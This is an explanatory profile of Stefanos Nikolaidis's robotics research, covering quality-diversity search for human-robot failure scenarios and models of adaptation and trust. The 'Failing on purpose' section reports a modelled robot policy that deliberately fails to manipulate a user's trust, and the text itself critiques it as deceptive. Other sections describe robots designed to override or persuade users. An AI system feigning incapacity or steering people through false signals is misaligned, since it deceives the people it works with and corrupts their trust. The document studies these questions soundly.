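# Stefanos Nikolaidis on algorithmic testing as a path to safe, aligned robots

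## Why Nikolaidis wants robots tested by algorithm

Stefanos Nikolaidis is a roboticist at the University of Southern California (USC), where he founded the Interactive and Collaborative Autonomous Robotics lab (ICAROS) in 2018. The lab lists him as an associate professor of computer science. He works on human-robot interaction, which deals with machines working alongside people. Since about 2020 he has argued that before a robot works among people, a computer program should search a simulation for the many different situations in which the robot fails. Developers testing by hand will not think of most of those situations, and trials with volunteers will rarely run into them.

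Nikolaidis's review of his group's work, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), starts with an invented kitchen accident. A robot arm helps a person steam vegetables. When the vegetables are done, the person empties the boiling water into a nearby sink and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. The developers test this with several participants, and every pair does well. They then install the robot in a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the person gets distracted and leaves the water in the pot. The robot does not detect this. It picks up the pot, stretches toward the stove, reaches the torque limits of its joints and drops the pot.

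The accident requires both a heavy pot and a long reach, because the torque on an arm's joints grows with the weight the arm holds and with how far out it holds it. The arm may manage an empty pot at full stretch or a full pot close by, so a tester who varied only the kitchen or only the person's behavior could easily miss the problem. More volunteers would not have helped either. If the laboratory stove stood near the sink, a thousand of them could have forgotten the water without causing the accident.

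### From user studies to a directed search

Nikolaidis objects to relying on user studies alone because they cover few environments and few kinds of behavior. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, a paper from his lab, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) point out that a study in which people used the robot freely would need a very large number of participants to reveal rare failures, and that the researchers would also have to protect those participants from the robot's unexpected movements. For illustration, if a failure occurs in one session out of a thousand, a study of thirty people with one session each has about a 3% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly three thousand sessions. Yet the same failure would occur about ten times a day across ten thousand homes that each used the robot once daily.

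Testing in simulation needs no volunteers and endangers no one, but there are too many possible tests to run them all. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that helps a joystick user reach one of two bottles on a table. Nine numbers described each test: two coordinates for each bottle and five sideways deviations in the person's path. Trying every combination of just ten values for each number would mean a billion tests. Their 64-core machine ran 10,000 in about twenty minutes, so a billion would take it almost four years, even for a task with a ten-second time limit. Describing a kitchen would require many more numbers. Where the robot or the person acts partly at random, each test must also be run several times.

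Nikolaidis rejects sampling tests at random because random samples rarely include extreme cases. When many objects are scattered over a table at random, the average distance between them comes out nearly the same each time, because near pairs and far pairs balance. Layouts with all the objects crowded together or all far apart almost never appear. An even spread of object positions therefore gives a very uneven spread of distances, and distance may determine whether the robot succeeds. Similarly, a tester who draws simulated people's actions from a model of typical behavior will learn how the robot does with typical people but will mostly miss unusual cases, such as someone forgetting the water.

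The remaining option is a search that uses the results of earlier tests to guide the choice of later ones. This requires defining what the search should look for.

### The terms, applied to the pot

A *policy* is the rule by which a robot or a person chooses an action in each situation. The kitchen robot's policy stays fixed during testing, while the simulated person's policy has settings that can make that person quick or slow, careful or forgetful. A *reward function* is a numerical score for outcomes that represents what a person or robot is trying to achieve. In the kitchen, it might add points for a pot on the stove and subtract points for spilled water or wasted time.

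A *scenario* is one test case, consisting of a particular environment and particular behavior by the people in it. Nikolaidis writes θ for the list of numbers that specifies a scenario, here the positions of the objects and the settings of the simulated person's policy. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in a scenario, from the start to success, failure or the time limit.

The *objective*, f(θ), is the number that the search is designed to maximize. For the pot, Nikolaidis sets it to the negative of the team's performance, so a dropped pot scores high. Actual tests use a positive number, such as the time taken, for the same purpose. In failure testing, the objective is high when the team's reward is low, though the objective and the reward function are easy to confuse.

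*Measures* are features along which the scenarios should vary. Nikolaidis picks two for the kitchen: m₁, how rationally the person acts, and m₂, the distance between the pot and the stove. They become the axes of a grid, the *archive*, and each cell of the grid keeps the best scenario found so far for its combination of values. "Best" here means worst for the team. If the archive has M cells and θᵢ is the scenario in cell i, the search tries to make the total

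J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

as large as possible, with an empty cell counting as zero. The total grows when the search fills an empty cell and when it finds a worse failure for a cell that already holds one. The name for this kind of search is *quality diversity* (QD): it looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen respects, where ordinary optimization looks for a single best one.

Forgetting the water gives the scenario a low value of m₁, the distant stove gives it a high value of m₂, and the dropped pot gives it a high objective. The search therefore stores it in the corner of the grid for irrational people in spread-out kitchens, replacing any milder accident already there.

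### Why a grid and not the worst case

Fontaine and Nikolaidis see little use in having an ordinary optimizer search for the single most damaging scenario, because that scenario is easy to find and unlikely to happen. For example, a person might steadily push the joystick of an assistive arm in the wrong direction, which would teach a developer almost nothing. It is more useful to learn the robot's limits, such as how erratic a person's input can become before the robot fails, or how far apart two objects must be before the robot can tell which one the person wants.

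The kitchen robot's developers could use a grid to answer questions of this kind. The row for forgetful people would show them the distance at which the drops begin. They might then have the robot weigh the pot before it reaches out, or refuse to install it in kitchens where the distance is greater. A single worst case would show them one dropped pot, but they would have to guess when else the robot would drop it.

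The joystick test gives some evidence that the three approaches differ in practice. When the measures were the person's rationality and the distance between the bottles, 10,000 random scenarios reached 22.3% of the cells on average, an optimizer looking for the worst case reached 24.8%, and a quality diversity search reached 62.8%. The size of quality diversity's advantage depends on the measures, however. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replaced rationality with the amount of noise in the person's movements, random sampling reached 48.4% and quality diversity 63.0%. The worst-case optimizer reached only 38.9%, less than random sampling, as one would expect of a method that keeps returning to the same bad spot.

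The pot example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because its author knew about the accident before he chose the measures, and a real developer would not. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call the choice of measures an important challenge. They suggest working in rounds, in which developers test with a first set of measures, study the failures, use them to define new measures and test again. The search can also find only the lapses that the model of the person can produce, so in the pot example the simulated person must be able to forget the water.

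### What user studies are still for

Algorithmic testing still leaves a need for human volunteers. Bhatt and colleagues call user studies "essential for understanding how users will interact with a robot" and present simulation as a complement to them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe how failures found in simulation can help researchers design a study with real people, whose results then help them decide what to simulate next. They also propose placing objects where the simulated failures happened and watching whether volunteers do the things that made the robot fail. This would help researchers distinguish plausible failures from unlikely ones.

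People can also say what a robot should do, including tasks that a search over simulated kitchens would never turn up. In *Humans and robots*, a profile in USC's student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, Nikolaidis recalls asking stroke patients at a Los Angeles rehabilitation center what they would want from a robot arm. One woman wanted it to comb her hair, because messy hair affected how she saw herself. His group later built a hair-combing system.

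### How he has made the case in public

In early 2022, Nikolaidis gave a talk titled *Towards Robust Human-Robot Interaction* at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (January 28), the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab (February 4) and Harvard's EconCS Group (February 11). In the abstract, he says that exploring simulated scenarios improves understanding of complicated systems and helps to avoid serious failures in the real world. He promised to show failures in shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot while it infers the person's goal and helps to reach it.

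The US National Science Foundation has funded the same program through a CAREER award, its grant for faculty early in their careers, titled "Enhancing the Robustness of Human-Robot Interactions via Automatic Scenario Generation" (award 2145077). Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) write in *CAREER*, a project poster for a May 2023 meeting of grant holders, that robots in the real world meet a wide variety of scenarios and a manual tester can miss many of them. The poster also describes a robotics curriculum for high-school students in South Los Angeles and pyribs, a free software library that lets other researchers run quality diversity searches.

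By November 2023, when he gave a talk at Georgia Tech with the title he later used for his review, Nikolaidis had broadened his case for testing. The talk's abstract lists state-of-the-art machine learning models alongside human-robot systems as things that need testing, and most of it describes a general framework for searching, generating and evaluating scenarios. Human-robot interaction had become one of several uses for the method. The applications at the end of the abstract include images of faces, robot gaits and warehouse layouts.

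A second change is in how the failures are used. In the 2022 abstract, they mainly help people understand a system. The 2024 review ends with the hypothesis that an archive of failures could also serve as training data, and with the hope that deployed robots can "continuously improve their robustness through simulated and real-world experiences". In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, which Nikolaidis co-supervised, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the search to collect material for retraining the robot. They observe that earlier work used these searches primarily to describe a robot's limits.

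### What "safe" and "aligned" mean here

Nikolaidis writes more often of robustness and efficiency than of safety and alignment, and his examples involve the everyday stakes of kitchens and workshops. The *Daily Trojan* profile reports that he finds putting robots into human teams very different from science-fiction stories of robots taking over. In this setting, a safe robot is one that fails less often in use, especially in ways that could hurt someone. An aligned robot acts as the person working with it prefers or intends.

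His March 2024 talk at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories (MERL), *Enhancing the Efficiency and Robustness of Human-Robot Interactions*, covers both. The first half is about robots that infer a teammate's preferences and help without waiting for instructions, and the second is about generating scenarios that make robots fail. He explained the first aim more fully to the newspaper, saying that a robot should adapt to its teammates' preferences and act in a way that they find acceptable and perceive as trustworthy. Being perceived as trustworthy is weaker than being trustworthy, and his earlier work on adaptation and trust has to deal with the difference.

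A robot can be safe or aligned without being both. The kitchen robot was dangerous even though it was trying to do exactly what the person wanted, which was to put the pot back on the stove. The joystick test shows the reverse, and also that a search for failures can detect misalignment if the objective depends on the person's goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis scored each scenario by how long the arm took to reach the bottle the person wanted. An arm that stayed beside the other bottle until time ran out counted as a failure, although it had broken nothing.

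## Robots that adapt to people and manage their trust, 2013 to 2018

Before Nikolaidis turned to automated testing, he built robots that adjust to the person they work with, first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) review this work, grouping it largely by whose reward function the robot maximizes. In the earliest studies, the robot learns and acts on the person's reward function. In later ones, it has its own reward function and tries to lead the person to a better way of doing the task. Mutual adaptation combines the two approaches, with the robot adjusting to the person while estimating how far the person will adjust to the robot.

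### Learning what the person wants

Mechanics on an assembly line have to meet fixed tolerances and completion times, but they do many details of the work their own way, so a robot assistant has to learn how a particular mechanic likes to work. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, borrowed a method from human teams, whose members swap jobs to learn each other's roles. In their task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

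The pair trains in a virtual environment, alternating between two phases. In the forward phase, each does its own job, and the robot records what the person does in each situation to predict the person's next move. In the rotation phase, the person takes over the drilling, and the robot adds a fixed bonus to its reward function for every drilling action the person chooses. The robot then computes a new policy, and the pair trains again.

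Thirty-six people took part in the experiment. Each described a preferred way of working, and the experimenters started the robot on a policy that clearly differed from it. The comparison group trained the robot by grading its actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard form of reinforcement learning. When the pairs then did the actual task, cross-training led to 71% more simultaneous movement and 41% less idle time for the person, and people trusted the robot more. Occupational Health & Safety's *Human/Robot Cross-Training Touted in MIT Study* (2013) quotes Nikolaidis, then a doctoral student, calling this the first evidence that switching roles improves human-robot teamwork. The experiment used one very simple task and compared cross-training with only one other method. The result is still plausible, because a demonstration shows the robot which action the person wants, while a bad grade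 only rules one out.

Cross-training builds a separate model of each person, which takes tediously many rounds when the task is complicated. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) shortened this process by using the observation that people tend to follow only a few main strategies, even when a task allows many. Their program sorts recorded sequences of human and robot actions into groups. It starts with random groups, calculates how often each action follows each other action within a group, moves every sequence to the group that makes it most likely, and repeats until no sequence moves. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for extra groups. Each group represents a type of user, and for each one the program uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function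 that would explain the recorded behavior.

With a new worker, the robot only has to infer the worker's type. It can then "choose actions aligned to the preference of that human", as Nikolaidis and colleagues put it. But the set of types is fixed, so the robot will treat someone who fits none of them as the nearest type.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

A robot should not simply follow a person who is mistaken about the task. Someone may steer a robot arm toward a bottle that is too heavy for it, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue in the 2017 summary that when the robot has information its user lacks, it is "no longer optimal for the robot to optimize the human reward function". The robot should instead maximize its own reward function, taking into account that its actions will change what the person does.

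Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that knows the true reward function while the person has to learn it. This reverses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot has to learn the person's reward function. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm clear a table three times. The arm cannot lift the farther of two bottles when that bottle is full, because of the same kind of torque limit that caused the kitchen accident, and it may also knock a bin off the table. The person knows neither fact. If the arm goes for both bottles, the team scores 4 when the person has moved the bin and emptied the far bottle, and 0 when the person has done neither. If the arm goes only for the near bottle, the team scores 3 when the person has moved the bin and 1 otherwise.

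If the person learns immediately from every mistake, trying both bottles from the start earns 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 points over three rounds, while trying only the near one earns 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The robot therefore tries both and fails, which shows the person what it cannot do. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this policy with one based on the assumption that a person who saw the result of any one robot action would understand the results of all of them. In a study of 60 people, the first policy earned 42% more reward than the second when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them. The first policy's model still overestimated people's learning, giving them a 90% chance of learning to empty the bottle after the first failure, when 73% did so in the second round.

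### Mutual adaptation

That robot started with an estimate of how readily people learn. With a stranger, a robot may have to work out how willing the person is to change at all. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) sets out the bounded-memory model, which assumes that people judge a robot's plan only by the robot's last few actions. If the robot's plan differs from the person's own, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps to the original plan. The person's *adaptability*, α, ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always does.

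Suppose a robot considers α equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the person refuses to switch. A person with α = 0.1 refuses 90% of the time and a person with α = 0.9 refuses 10% of the time, so the probability that α is 0.1 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The chance that this person will give way at the next disagreement has fallen from 50% to 18%. After a second refusal, the probability that α is 0.1 reaches almost 99%. At some point the robot expects to lose more by insisting than it would gain from the better plan, so it follows the person.

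A robot that insists on its own plan loses more in some tasks than in others. When a person and a robot carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table stays where it is, so the robot has to yield to a stubborn partner to get anything done. In shared autonomy, only the robot moves things. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that an arm maximizing task performance alone would ignore the joystick, so they added a penalty for disagreement. Reaching the better of two bottles earned 11 points, reaching the other earned 10, and each time step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the extra point outweighs three steps of disagreement at the full penalty, but not four.

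They tested this on 51 people, who used a joystick to have an arm clear two bottles from a table, three times each. Each participant first chose which bottle the arm should take, and the experimenters then made the other one the better goal. For one group, the arm always went to the better bottle. For a second group, it always helped with the bottle the person wanted. The third group had the mutually adapting arm, which steered toward the better bottle but gave way to people who seemed stubborn.

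Of the 17 people with the obliging arm, 15 took their original bottle every time. Of the 16 with the mutually adapting arm, 12 went to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. The mutually adapting group rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than people whose arm did not adapt to them. The obliging arm got the highest trust ratings, but its lead over the mutually adapting arm was not statistically significant. The groups were so small that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

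The study shows that many people will yield to a persistent robot and still trust it. It could not show whether they were right to yield, because the "better" bottle was better only in that the experimenters gave it 11 points. The study was not small for its field. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 reports on people and machines that adapt to each other. It includes two of Nikolaidis's other studies, which had 69 and 170 participants. Several other studies in the review had ten or fewer.

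### Whose intention the robot serves

In most of Nikolaidis's examples, the person and the robot want the same result but know different things. Someone who learned that a bottle was too heavy for the robot's arm would presumably choose the other one, so a robot that resists the person's choice may still be doing what the person intends. The mathematics does not guarantee this, because designers choose the robot's reward function, and the same equations apply if it conflicts with what the person would want even when fully informed. The 2017 summary suggests that a home robot could "nudge" its user to take breaks and sleep more, but a user may know the benefits of sleep and still want to stay up.

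The shared-autonomy model accounts for the person's wishes through a penalty for disagreement, meant to preserve trust because people may stop using a robot they distrust. The robot pursues its designers' idea of good performance and defers to the person when the penalty for continuing would be too large. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that removing the penalty produces an arm that always overrules the user, while setting adaptability to zero and valuing the bottles equally produces one that always obeys. Designers, not users, choose these settings. In simulations with completely stubborn users (α = 0), the arm sometimes still went to its own preferred bottle, because it was nearly there by the time it recognized their stubbornness.

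Nikolaidis and colleagues tested whether speech would help the robot persuade people, using an online version of the table-carrying task with 151 participants. The robot needed to face the door because its sensors would otherwise have a poor view of the exit, but the experimenters arranged the scene so that people would prefer to turn the table the other way. When the robot pushed back without speaking, 60% of people adopted its plan. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it could instead give an order such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all of them did.

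People trusted the robot as much when it gave orders as when it stayed silent, but its claim to know best did not keep trust at that level. One participant wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". People were thus more willing to follow an instruction than to believe a claim that the robot knew better. But the robot never gave its actual reason, the view of the door, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to an explanation they could check.

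### Trust as a hidden variable

Siddhartha Srinivasa, who supervised Nikolaidis's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, told the Daily Trojan that everyone has a rough idea of what trusting someone means, "but how do you turn that into a mathematical model?" In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard framework for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot infers it from whether the person intervenes, and changes it by succeeding or failing. It keeps a probability for each possible trust level, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their expected total reward, including the value of what it will learn. The models of user types and adaptability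 work in much the same way.

In the test task, a robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it try or takes the object, which scores 0.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Letting it try pays if the believed chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | above 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | above 67% |
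| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | above 75% |

The last column follows from the other two. If the person believes the robot has probability b of succeeding with the glass, letting it try is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9, which is positive only when b exceeds 0.75. In the model, people gradually become more likely to let the robot try as b rises. They do so 5% of the time when b is 0.5, half the time at 0.75 and 86% of the time at 0.9. The more they trust the robot, the higher b is.

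Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, more steeply when trust was high. Including trust only slightly improved predictions of people's choices (log-likelihood of −153.37, against −156.40 without trust), and the model with trust had more parameters to fit.

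The resulting policy starts with the bottles, where people lose nothing if the robot fails, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a policy that ignores trust and starts with the glass, the most valuable object. In an online study with 201 people, the trust-based policy earned significantly more reward, and people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In a study with a real robot and 20 people, it again earned significantly more reward. With the trust-based policy, nobody intervened on the can, and people intervened 71% less often on the glass.

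In both studies the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was a mistake that lost the team points, and greater trust could only help. The results therefore support using trust calibration to correct too little trust, but do not test whether it can correct too much. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two policies. The trust-based policy changed the order of events, so that people had already seen the robot succeed several times when it reached for the glass.

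### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. The expected reward for letting it try is then 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in. They allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so that dropping one would lose little reward. Under the computed policy, the robot first reaches for the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person takes the can, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If the person lets it try, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles and then reaches for the glass, by which time the person will probably intervene.

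No participant worked with this policy. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its mean reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust. Both scores are worse than the 0 a person would get by clearing the whole table alone. The robot in the model must eventually reach for every object and cannot leave the glass to the person or give a warning.

One objection is that such a robot manipulates its user by pretending to be clumsier than it is to change what the person does. Chen and colleagues offer no direct defense, but they remark that human teammates would use language to set expectations and that their robot arm cannot speak. That limitation is specific to their machine, and a warning on a screen might serve the same purpose. They also assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, because both share the same measure of success. That assumption strengthens the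 objection, since the policy depends on people believing the failures are genuine. Once users learn that the robot sometimes drops things deliberately, they will learn little about its ability from a dropped bottle.

A better reply is that the failures lower trust in the robot's handling of the glass to a level it deserves. But they also falsely teach the person that the robot cannot manage a bottle. The model cannot separate these two effects because it represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The robot in the game-theoretic study also chose to fail, but at a lift it could not do, so people learned something true.

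Maximizing trust gave the worse result in the 2018 simulations. This counts against reading Nikolaidis's stated aim in the Daily Trojan, that workers should perceive robots as trustworthy, as a reason to maximize trust. Matching trust to a robot's ability requires knowing that ability, but the 90% failure rate in the model is an assumption. In practice someone would have to measure it, which is one use for systematic testing.

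### Adaptation work in 2025

Nikolaidis has continued this research alongside his work on testing. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) return to the idea of user types but allow a partner to change strategy halfway through a task. The earlier models held adaptability fixed. Their software agent plays a cooking game with a human partner. It learns groups of strategies from recorded games between other programs and trains with simulated partners from each group. During a game, it gives more weight to the groups that best predict the partner's actions. It also restores a little weight to every group at each step so that it can quickly revise its estimate of the partner's strategy.

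In a study with 119 people, the agent scored significantly higher than two other agents, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those two. When paired with simulated partners, it did worse than the simpler of those two in a kitchen layout that strictly divides the work. Li and colleagues caution that it can adapt only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

The ICAROS Lab also lists a 2025 paper by Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić on learning a person's reward function. Their method learns from the choices users make while customizing a robot, on the assumption that users explore behaviors that interest them and skip the rest.

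*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) addresses a simpler cause of poor coordination, which is that people cannot see behind them. Its simulated kitchen robot tracks what its partner has had a chance to notice, assuming a 120-degree field of view. The robot may walk beside the person for a few steps so that the person sees the onion it is carrying. This influences the person's next move, as the deliberate failures would, but by giving the person accurate information.

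In simulations over six kitchen layouts, teams with this robot needed 152 actions on average, compared with 165 for a robot that assumed the person could see everything. Hsu and colleagues then tested it with 27 people in two of the layouts. In a ∩-shaped kitchen, people understood the situation more accurately and interrupted their own actions less often. In a kitchen with a central island, where they could easily see what was happening, the robot made no significant difference. Some participants found its movements confusing.

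## Searching for failures between people and robots, 2020 to 2024

A robot that infers what its partner wants will sometimes be wrong. Starting in 2020, Nikolaidis and his students wrote programs that search for situations where this happens. In his 2024 review, Nikolaidis describes the search as a loop. The program proposes the numbers that specify a scenario, builds the scene in a simulator, runs the robot and a simulated person in it, and updates an archive with the result. It then uses the archive to decide what to propose next.

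### From random changes to a guided search

The quality diversity search in the joystick test was MAP-Elites, a method that other researchers published in 2015. Fontaine and Nikolaidis started it with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picked a stored scenario at random and changed it slightly, typically moving each bottle by about a centimeter and each point on the person's path by half that. Each new scenario added to the archive could then be changed in turn to reach neighboring cells.

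MAP-Elites treats every direction of change as equally promising, which wastes simulations once the nearby cells are full. CMA-ME, which Nikolaidis and his colleagues published in 2020, instead moves toward whatever improves the archive most. For a new scenario θ′, the improvement is

Δ = f(θ′) − f_A(θ′),

where f_A(θ′) is the score of the scenario already in that cell, or zero if the cell is empty. CMA-ME draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by Δ, and shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the highest-ranked ones. It takes this updating rule from CMA-ES, the worst-case optimizer in the joystick test, which ranks scenarios by f alone and so tends to stay in one bad spot.

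CMA-ME has the opposite fault and leaves too early. Suppose it finds a scenario scoring 99 in a cell whose occupant scored 0.3. The improvement is 98.7, and the search moves that way. If it then finds one scoring 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, and it turns elsewhere just as it is closing in on a severe failure. CMA-MAE, a later method by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, corrects this by comparing each new scenario with an acceptance threshold t, which rises gradually:

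t ← (1 − α)t + αf(θ′).

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, not the adaptability it stood for earlier. In the review's example, α is 0.5 and five scenarios that each score 100 land in the same cell, one after another.

| Scenario | Threshold before | Improvement | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 93.75 |
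| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 96.88 |

CMA-ME would have counted improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Setting α to 1 reproduces that behavior, and setting it to 0 keeps the threshold at its starting value, which turns the method back into CMA-ES.

The gradual threshold is especially useful when many failures score the same, as they do whenever a test has a time limit. In the joystick test, every run that timed out scored 10 seconds. Once CMA-ME has put a timeout in each cell it can reach, further timeouts there bring no improvement, so nothing guides the search. Under CMA-MAE with α at 0.5, the threshold is 5 in a cell that has received one timeout and 8.75 in a cell that has received three. Another timeout exceeds the threshold by 5 in the first cell and by 1.25 in the second, so the search drifts toward kinds of failure it has found less often.

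### Repairing scenes and predicting results

A program that places objects freely will put some of them out of the robot's reach or inside one another. Nikolaidis's group lets the search propose such scenes, then repairs them with the smallest possible edit. The repair is a mixed-integer program, a form of optimization that can handle yes-or-no conditions such as whether an object lies within a given area. In the 2023 study by Bhatt and colleagues, it minimizes the total squared displacement needed to bring every object inside a work area with no overlaps. Because the repair moves a stray object only to the nearest edge, the search could propose positions farther and farther outside without penalty. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract the size of the repair from the objective.

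The other obstacle is simulation time, since one run of a collaborative task can take a couple of minutes and a search needs thousands of runs. Bhatt and colleagues trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the result of a simulation, alongside the search. An inner loop searches using only the network's predictions and fills a temporary archive with scenarios. An outer loop selects some of these scenarios, repairs them, runs them in the real simulator, adds them to the true archive and retrains the network on the results. The predictions are poor at first and the search exploits the network's mistakes, but retraining on those scenarios helps correct them.

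The network's predictions were not very precise. In the package-labeling task described below, which had a 100-second limit, its predicted completion times were off by about 3.4 seconds on average, and only 2 to 4% of scenarios landed in exactly the cell it predicted. These errors matter less because only simulated results enter the true archive. The predictions were good enough to spread the candidates out, as the method requires.

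### The joystick study

Fontaine and Nikolaidis presented the joystick study at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2021. The robot ran *hindsight optimization*, a widely used shared-autonomy method that uses the person's input to estimate the probability of each goal, then moves to reduce the expected remaining cost. The simulated person steered straight to the chosen bottle, apart from the five sideways deviations of up to five centimeters each. Adding a third bottle did not change the ranking of the search methods. MAP-Elites filled 57.4% of the cells, random sampling 41.9% and CMA-ES 34.5%.

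Some failures were predictable. When the bottles stood close together and the person steered erratically, the robot went to the wrong one. But the robot also failed with people who steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the person wanted the rear one, the robot approached the front bottle on its way and stopped there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which assigned a constant cost to each moment spent far from a goal and a smaller, shrinking cost near one. Passing the front bottle lowered the cost assigned to it, so the robot inferred with near certainty that the person wanted that bottle. The simulated person also pushed the joystick more gently as the arm neared the next point on the path, and the robot's own motion cancelled the push. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the shrinking term, the robot reached the right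 bottle in this case and in an example with erratic steering. They suggested that designers base the distance at which the lower cost begins on the gap between the objects. According to the 2024 review, the group used these failures to refine the cost function.

They also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick, so those failures were not artifacts of the simulation. However, the simulated person pushed gently, which made the failures look worse. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a user who pushed as hard as possible would always free the arm eventually, but only by fighting it. In practice, a case recorded in the archive as a total failure would often be an annoying struggle.

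The same search can compare two robots. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tried *linear policy blending*, which averages the person's command with the robot's, in a scene with an obstacle on a table. When the person steered around one side and the robot around the other, the average of the two safe paths led into the obstacle, as theorists had predicted. Hindsight optimization avoided the collision because it treats the person's joystick input only as evidence of their goal.

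### The package study

Bhatt and colleagues moved to a longer task, in which a person labels three packages on an L-shaped table while a robot arm stamps them. The two cannot work on the same package at once. The robot guesses which package the person is heading for and goes to the nearest other one it has not yet stamped. The simulated person walks a near-optimal path to the chosen package regardless of what the robot does. The search varied only the positions of the packages, given by six numbers, to make the task take as long as possible.

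They ran the package task with two pairs of measures. The first pair was the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong guess. The second was the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting. They also repeated the joystick task and later let the search vary the person's speed and rationality in the package task. The table gives each method's average total score J after 10,000 simulations. Scores are comparable only within a column.

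| Method | Joystick | Packages: distance and wrong guesses | Packages: path and waiting | Packages: distance and wrong guesses, person also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 | 65,514 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 | 81,006 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 | 120,687 |
| Surrogate with CMA-MAE | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 | 120,790 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 | 106,573 |

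The last method uses the network's gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each scenario parameter on the predicted result.

The surrogate helped most when the simulated person's speed and rationality were fixed. It gave no advantage over plain CMA-MAE when they could vary, probably because small changes in a person's behavior alter the whole run and are hard to predict. This is a concern for the method because varied human behavior is much of what Nikolaidis wants to test. MAP-Elites, the simplest of the guided methods, did about as well as the surrogate methods when the measures were path length and waiting time. In the joystick task, where a simulation lasts seconds, the surrogate methods needed more computing time than the others to reach the same score.

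Bhatt and colleagues re-enacted four scenarios with a real arm and a camera tracking the person's hand:

- The robot recognized the person's goal late, had already set off for the same package and had to go all the way back to another.
- The robot guessed the person's goal correctly, but its straight path brought it close to the limits of its joints and it had to stop and replan.
- The two worked smoothly until only one package remained for both of them, and one had to wait.
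- The robot was 90% sure of a wrong guess, but this had little effect on the total time.

In each case the person copied the simulated person's movements. Bhatt and colleagues claim only that the failures will occur "if users act in a certain way". The re-enactments confirm how the robot responds to those movements, but leave open whether anyone would make them unprompted. The search also exploited errors in the developers' own software, including a faulty description of the arm that made some reachable places unreachable in simulation. The developers fixed these errors.

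### How often would these failures happen?

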